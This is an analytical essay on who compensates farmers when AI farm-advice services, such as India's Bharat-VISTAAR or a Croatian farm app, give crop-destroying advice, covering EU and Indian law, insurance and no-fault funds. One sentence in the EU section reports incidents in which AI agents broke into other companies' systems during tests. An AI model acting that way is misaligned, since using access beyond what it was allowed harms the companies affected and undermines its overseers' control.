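Suppose a farmer in Croatia asks a new farm app which weedkiller to use on two hectares of potatoes. The app recommends one meant for maize, which kills potatoes worth €10,000. She proves that the app was defective and that its advice caused the loss.

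She may still get nothing, because the directive compensates people for damaged property but excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. If she grew all the potatoes to sell, the exclusion probably covers the whole crop. She cannot claim the lost sales separately either, because the directive does not cover pure economic loss, which is financial loss without compensable damage.

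The recitals explain the exclusion by the directive's aim of compensating natural persons, not companies. That explanation makes sense for a large agricultural business, which can insure its crops and negotiate with its suppliers, but much less sense for a woman whose household lives on two hectares of potatoes, because she is as much a natural person as the patient is.

A farmer who eats some of the crop has a better argument, because the directive covers property with both private and professional uses. According to the institute, the company has to prove that the use was exclusively professional. A farmer whose family keeps 1% of the potatoes could recover €10,000 if the court treats the whole crop as one piece of mixed-use property, but only €100 if it treats the potatoes for sale as separate property. The directive does not specify which treatment is correct. Someone who grows sugar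 beet for a factory could not use this argument.

Even this improves on the 1985 directive, which covered only property that the owner used mainly for private purposes and excluded the first €500 of damage. The new directive's exclusion for professional use applies only to property, so a farmer poisoned by a wrong dose could claim for the injury even though she was at work. But the directive would not cover the purely financial loss from a wrong planting date.

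### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The potato farmer could still sue for negligence under Croatian law, but without the new directive's help with evidence and proof. The European Commission had planned a second law for claims like hers.

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* describes its main provisions, which would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and presume causation under certain conditions. The directive would have helped the farmer only partly, because she would still have had to prove fault, and the rules on evidence applied to "high-risk" AI systems, which probably would not have included a farm chatbot.

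In February 2025 the Commission said it intended to drop the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among governments. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) suggests that American criticism of EU regulation may also have contributed. The official notice of withdrawal appeared on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

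Some politicians want the withdrawn liability proposal back. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members called for a new liability law in a European Parliament debate in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full set of rules. But that act works mainly through supervision and fines, and it gives a farmer no right to compensation if wrong AI advice kills a crop. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, reports that the Commission defended the withdrawal.

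Much of the renewed interest comes from this year's incidents in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems during tests. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member, wants a law that also covers the testing and development of AI. Such a law could help a company whose systems an agent has damaged, but it would help the potato farmer only if it also covered bad advice and property used for work.

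## India's public advice services and redress without a lawsuit

The Indian government runs two AI services for farmers, Kisan e-Mitra and Bharat-VISTAAR. Both are free, which helps farmers who could not pay for advice. But because the services are free, farmers probably can't use India's cheapest courts if the advice is wrong.

### What the two services answer

Kisan e-Mitra, launched in 2023, answers questions about government schemes, mainly one that pays eligible farmers ₹6,000 a year. According to Wadhwani AI's *Empowering Millions of Indian Farmers with Instant AI Chatbot Support*, the software sorts each question into one of 49 categories, looks up the farmer's record and fills in a template. It works in 11 languages, including English. Templates leave little room for hallucination, but a farmer may still get the wrong template or an answer based on an outdated record. The usual harm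 would be a late or missed instalment of ₹2,000, a little over $20.

Official counts of its use are inconsistent. In March 2025 a minister reported 9.2 million questions in total and over 20,000 a day, according to Hindusthan Samachar's *Use of AI to Address Challenges in Agricultural Sector*. Press Information Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transforming Indian Agriculture* (2026) gives 9.3 million by December 2025 and over 8,000 a day. Even at the lower rate, the total should have grown by about two million in those nine months, but the reported increase is only 100,000.

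Bharat-VISTAAR, launched on 17 February 2026, handles riskier questions. Its assistant, Bharati, advises on pests, fertiliser, soil and weather as well as government schemes, and draws on farming guidance from the Indian Council of Agricultural Research (ICAR). Tech Observer reports a budget of ₹1.5 billion and a phone line for farmers without smartphones.

The service started in Hindi and English, with a plan to add nine languages within six months. In November, the newspaper Andhra Jyothy reported that the state of Telangana had only just signed an agreement to offer the chatbot and voice service in Telugu. A WhatsApp version was to follow within 45 to 60 days.

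Bharat-VISTAAR had reached just over 300,000 farmers and handled 7.2 million questions by July, according to IndiAgri's *AI reaches over 5.28 crore farmers, but Centre yet to assess impact* (2026). That is about 24 questions per farmer, but only one farmer for every 500 or so farm holdings in India. The title of *How Bharat-VISTAAR Is Connecting 140M+ Farmers to Smarter Agriculture*, from the government's policy think tank, NITI Aayog, suggests a much larger reach. When a member of parliament asked in March how many farmers had joined, the agriculture ministry's written reply gave no number.

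Maharashtra has its own version, MahaVISTAAR. The World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026) reports over 3 million downloads in a few months, though many people download apps they never use. MahaVISTAAR shows where its information comes from, so that farmers "know they can trust it". Naming the source gives the farmer something to check and, after a loss, some evidence of where the mistake arose, but it doesn't prove that the model read the source correctly.

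Nobody appears to have published accuracy figures for either national service. IndiAgri reports that a minister told parliament in July that the government had not specifically assessed what AI has done for farming. The nearest thing to a test result is a slide about an early VISTAAR bot by Singh, who also led the 2024 Farmer.Chat paper. Using GPT-4 Turbo to rank the retrieved passages cut the share of answers with hallucinations from 23% to zero and the share with irrelevant information from 37% to 3%, at six times the cost. The slide is from 2024, so it is weak evidence about the service farmers use now.

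No well-documented case exists of a farmer losing a crop because of either service, but this is only slightly reassuring because few farm losses of any kind reach the public record. Some harm would also be hard to trace to a wrong answer. The Secretariat's *AI In Agriculture* reports a worry among experts that AI advice could lead too many farmers to grow the same crop and cause prices to crash. All of those farmers would then lose money, even though the advice each received might have been sensible.

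### Terms of use that callers never see

The Secretariat also found it unclear who would be responsible for losses after AI advice. The websites behind the services have terms meant to protect the government. The Indian Council of Agricultural Research accepts no responsibility for the accuracy of its portal, rules out liability for itself and the government, and tells users to get "any appropriate professional advice" before acting. The portal that carries Kisan e-Mitra has a narrower disclaimer. The Department of Agriculture and Farmers Welfare regrets any error and says the National Informatics Centre, which hosts the site, is not liable, but does not mention its own liability.

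Both notices concern websites. A farmer who phones Bharat-VISTAAR has not seen ICAR's terms, so a court may well hesitate to apply them to the call. The advice to consult a professional is also odd, because so few Indian farmers get help from extension staff.

### Free services under the Consumer Protection Act

The Consumer Protection Act 2019 lets people take complaints to a district commission without a lawyer. There is no fee if they paid ₹500,000 or less for the goods or service. The commission is meant to decide within three months, or five if it needs laboratory tests, although many cases take much longer. Farmers used this route successfully under the previous Act. In National Seeds Corporation v. M. Madhusudhan Reddy (2012), the Supreme Court upheld their compensation for crops that failed because of defective seed.

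But the Act's definition of "service" excludes services provided free of charge. In the leading case on that exclusion, Indian Medical Association v. V.P. Shantha (1995), the Supreme Court classified hospitals and clinics by which patients they charge.

- If everyone pays, consumer law applies.
- If nobody pays, it does not apply. A token registration fee makes no difference.
- If some patients pay and others are treated free, it applies to all of them. The court reasoned that the paying patients cover the cost of the rest, and that the law should not give poor patients worse protection than rich ones.

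The court also held that taxes do not count as payment for treatment in a government hospital, because a taxpayer gets no particular service in return. A doctor's salary does not count either, since the hospital does not pay it on behalf of any one patient. In 2024 two judges suggested that a larger bench should reconsider the case, but a three-judge bench declined, and the ruling still stands.

No reported Indian decision applies this reasoning to a chatbot. If a court did, Kisan e-Mitra and Bharat-VISTAAR would fall outside the Act, because they are free to everyone and taxes pay for them. A charity's farm app would probably fall outside it too, because a donor's grant looks more like the doctor's salary than a fee for one farmer's question. A commercial chatbot with paying subscribers resembles the third kind of hospital, so its free users have a good argument that the Act protects them.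 The company could reply that the court in the hospital case was concerned with access to medical care, but that reply would be weaker if the user's question was medical.

A farmer who buys weedkiller from a dealer and follows the dealer's bad advice can at least bring a consumer complaint, but probably not if the same advice came from the government.

The Act's product liability chapter, which is new in the 2019 version, offers little more. It defines a product as something in a "gaseous, liquid, or solid state" that a seller can deliver, and software on a distant server does not fit that definition well. The chapter could help if a pesticide company offers a free app to its customers, because the weedkiller is certainly a product, the farmer paid for it, and its maker is liable for inadequate instructions. Unlike the new European rules, the chapter does not exclude property used for work,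 so a dead crop could count as damage, but purely economic loss does not.

That leaves an ordinary negligence claim in a civil court, where the fact that the advice was free is not a complete defence. In State of Haryana v. Santra (2000), a woman became pregnant after a free sterilisation at a government hospital, and the Supreme Court upheld damages against the state for the surgeon's negligence. But a civil case can take many years, and the farmer would have to show that careless testing or design caused the loss. The legal costs could easily exceed the value of a smallholder's crop.

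### Rules for patients

India has a rule on AI advice for patients that it lacks for farmers. The Telemedicine Practice Guidelines, issued in March 2020, forbid AI platforms from counselling patients or prescribing medicines. AI may help a doctor assess a patient, but the doctor has to deliver the advice.

The guidelines still seem to be in force. They are an appendix to the 2002 medical conduct regulations, which new regulations replaced in August 2023. Three weeks later, the National Medical Commission suspended the new regulations and restored the old ones.

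The guidelines are weakest on enforcement. The regulator's penalty is to blacklist a platform, which bars doctors from using it but would not affect a general chatbot that employs no doctors. The guidelines don't define the difference between general health information and counselling. They also do not clearly permit or forbid the use of ASHABot, which answers questions from health workers rather than doctors.

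A breach of the guidelines could still help an injured patient. In Poonam Verma v. Ashwin Patel (1996), a homeopath treated a man's fever with conventional drugs, and the man died. The Supreme Court held that practising a system of medicine without being qualified in it was negligence in itself. This rule favours patients much more than the New York decision about the chiropractor does. A patient could argue that a company whose chatbot prescribes drugs in breach of the guidelines is negligent for the same reason, without having to examine how the company tested the model. The company would answer that the 1996 rule concerns people who treat patients, and no court has decided the question.

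The government has no immediate plans for a new law. The India AI Governance Guidelines, which the IT ministry published in November 2025, say that existing laws can deal with most AI risks for now. They recommend grading liability by what each company does, how risky the use is and whether the company took proper care. They also ask organisations to give people a way to report harm, and propose a national database of AI incidents. The guidelines are not binding, and they do not remove the exclusion of free services.

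### Complaint lines

A farmer whose crop has died therefore needs a remedy that does not depend on winning a case. The table compares four such remedies. Its ratings for speed and effect are rough judgements because nobody has tested these remedies for AI advice.

| Remedy | Who pays | Likely speed | Effect on the provider's care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint line | Provider | Days or weeks | Strong if someone acts on the complaints |
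| Crop insurance | Farmers and taxpayers | After the harvest | None |
| Insurance bought by the deployer | Deployer or its funder | Months | Strong if errors raise the premium |
| No-fault fund | Contributors to the fund | Weeks or months | Weak if everyone contributes the same |

A complaint line is the cheapest form of redress and can prevent further harm. If one farmer reports that Bharat-VISTAAR recommended the wrong weedkiller for sesame, staff can correct the answer before the next farmer asks. The central government tells departments to resolve cases from its general complaints portal within 21 days, but that is slow during the spraying season. Staff handling complaints about dangerous advice would need the power to block an answer the same day.

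India already has people who could staff it. Kisan Sarathi, another government service, lets farmers talk to experts in 13 regional languages, according to the Press Information Bureau. The government also runs call centres for farmers, where advisers have begun to use Krishi Saathi, an AI tool described in Wadhwani AI's *Automated news alerts powering smarter agri-decisions*. The tool so far supplies weather updates, but there are plans to extend it to plant protection. If the adviser's tool and the farmer's chatbot come to rely on the same model or library, the adviser may repeat the chatbot's mistake.

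Complaint staff can apologise and correct the record, but they usually have no money to give out. The farmer still bears the loss.

### Crop insurance and a spraying mistake

India heavily subsidises its main crop insurance scheme, the Pradhan Mantri Fasal Bima Yojana. According to the Press Information Bureau's February paper, farmers pay a premium of 2% of the insured sum for food crops and oilseeds in the monsoon season. Between 2016 and 2025, this scheme and a smaller weather-based one paid out about ₹1.9 trillion, an average of roughly ₹8,000 per successful application. That total was more than five times what farmers contributed.

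It would rarely help a farmer who sprayed the wrong chemical. The scheme covers drought, flood, pests and other risks that the farmer cannot prevent, and it excludes preventable ones. For most losses, it also pays according to the average yield in the area, often a village council, and not the yield of one farm. The payment is

(threshold yield − actual average yield) ÷ threshold yield × sum insured.

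Suppose farmers in a village grow 200 hectares of a crop that normally yields 1,000 kg per hectare, and their insurance pays out only if the village average falls below 800 kg. One farmer follows bad advice and kills a hectare of the crop. The village average falls to 995 kg, so nobody gets a payout. If a drought then cuts the average to 600 kg, every insured farmer gets 25% of the sum insured, including the one whose crop was already dead.

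The formula could also produce a payout for losses caused by bad advice. If a popular chatbot gave the same bad advice to half the village and their crops failed completely, the average would fall to 500 kg and the formula would give a payout of 37.5%. The insurer might refuse to pay because the loss was preventable, but it would first have to find out what had happened. If it did pay, taxpayers and other farmers would bear most of the cost of the chatbot's mistake, and the provider would have no reason to improve.

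The state of Maharashtra pays ₹200,000 to the family of a farmer who dies in certain accidents, including pesticide poisoning. The family doesn't have to prove who was at fault, so wrong advice from a chatbot should not affect the claim.

### Insurance bought by the deployer

Ordinary liability insurance pays what the deployer legally owes, so it is little use to Indian farmers if the deployer of a free service probably owes them nothing. A deployer could instead buy insurance that pays the farmer directly whenever a logged answer was wrong and the crop died as a result.

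The price would depend mostly on how often wrong answers destroy crops. Take the 7.2 million questions that Bharat-VISTAAR had handled by July, and suppose that a tenth were about chemicals, that one in 10,000 of those led to a lost crop, and that the average loss was ₹50,000. The total is

7,200,000 × 0.1 × 0.0001 × ₹50,000 = ₹3.6 million,

or half a rupee per question. That is about 0.24% of the service's budget, before the insurer's own costs. If one chemical question in 100 led to a lost crop, the bill would be ₹360 million, or 24% of the budget. All of these rates are invented, because nobody has measured how often a wrong answer destroys a crop.

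One of the better arguments for insurance is that an insurer would have to measure the risk of wrong advice. The insurer could ask for test results before setting a premium and charge less if software checks every dose against the official label. But insurers would worry about many claims at once, because a single faulty update could give thousands of farmers the same wrong dose. They would probably cap the total they pay, and the government might have to cover losses above the cap.

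### Compensation without proof of fault

The best-known no-fault fund is the American one for vaccine injuries, which began in 1988. Its money comes from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. An official table lists injuries and the period after vaccination in which each must appear. If a patient's injury matches the table, the programme presumes the vaccine caused it unless there is evidence of another cause. Patients do not have to prove anyone was careless, but contested cases can still take years.

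Chatbot answers vary far more than vaccine doses, so a table of harms would be difficult to write for all of them. It would be feasible for pesticides. India's regulator publishes the crops and doses approved for each product. A fund could pay if

1. the service's log shows that it recommended a product not approved for that crop, or a dose above the approved one,
2. the farmer bought the product after receiving the answer, and
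3. a local farm officer confirms damage that this product typically causes.

A fixed payment per hectare would avoid arguments about the expected harvest. The log would also make fraud harder, since a farmer whose crop had died in a drought could not get a wrong answer afterwards and blame it for the loss. Wu, in Anhui, would have met the first condition if China had such a fund. Someone who heard the advice from a neighbour would need the neighbour's log. The fund would not cover bad advice about planting dates, because there is no official label to compare it with and the weather affects the result too much.

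Harm from wrong medical advice is harder to compensate. A fund could compensate patients whom a chatbot told to take more than the dose on a medicine's label. But patients who stay at home on a chatbot's advice are often already ill, so a village health worker can't tell how much of the harm came from the delay.

A government scheme in India pays ₹200,000 for a death and ₹50,000 for a serious injury in hit-and-run accidents where nobody can identify the driver. In January 2024 the Supreme Court noted that there had been 67,387 hit-and-run accidents in 2022, yet the scheme received only 205 claims in the financial year 2022–23. Many families had probably never heard of the scheme, and the court ordered the police to tell them about it. A fund for bad advice would have the same problem unless the advice service told farmers when it had given them a wrong answer.

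If taxpayers financed the fund, it would also do nothing to make providers careful. Providers should therefore finance it, and their contributions should rise with the number of wrong answers that auditors find in their logs. If contributions rose with the number of claims instead, a provider could pay less by not telling farmers about the fund.

### Would liability drive useful services away?

Vaccines also show how liability can drive useful products off the market. In the early 1980s, American parents sued the makers of a whooping cough vaccine, several makers stopped selling it, and the price rose steeply. Congress created the fund partly to keep the remaining makers in the market.

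A charity has even more reason to withdraw than a vaccine maker, because it earns nothing from its good answers. Suppose a free service gives a million answers that gain farmers an average of ₹20 per answer, and its mistakes cost farmers ₹4 million in total. Farmers are ₹16 million better off. But if the charity has to pay for the mistakes, it owes ₹4 million and has no income from the service to cover it. It may close the service, or keep advising on planting dates but stop naming pesticide doses, which would send farmers back to the dealers.

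Immunity would keep the service open, but it would give the charity less reason to be careful. A safety check costing ₹1 million that could prevent ₹3 million of losses is worth buying, but a charity that never has to pay for its mistakes may prefer to spend the money on reaching more villages. Indian law shields people from negligence claims when they help road accident victims, but the case for shielding a charity's chatbot is weaker. A passer-by acts once, in an emergency, while a charity has months to test its dosing advice before offering it to a million people.

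The worry that charities might withdraw their services is a much better reason to limit what they pay than to leave farmers with nothing. Donors and ministries that fund a free service could include the insurance premium in the grant, as they already do for vehicles and buildings. The law could then cap the charity's liability for crop losses at the insured amount, provided it keeps logs and checks doses against the official label. The cap should not cover injuries, since a poisoned farmer may need care for years.

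The argument is weaker for Bharat-VISTAAR. Compensating farmers for a few thousand lost crops would not bankrupt the government, which has political reasons to keep a flagship service running. It could start a small compensation fund in one state, perhaps Telangana, where the Telugu service is new, and count the claims for two seasons. That would produce the first real figures on how often the service's advice destroys a crop.
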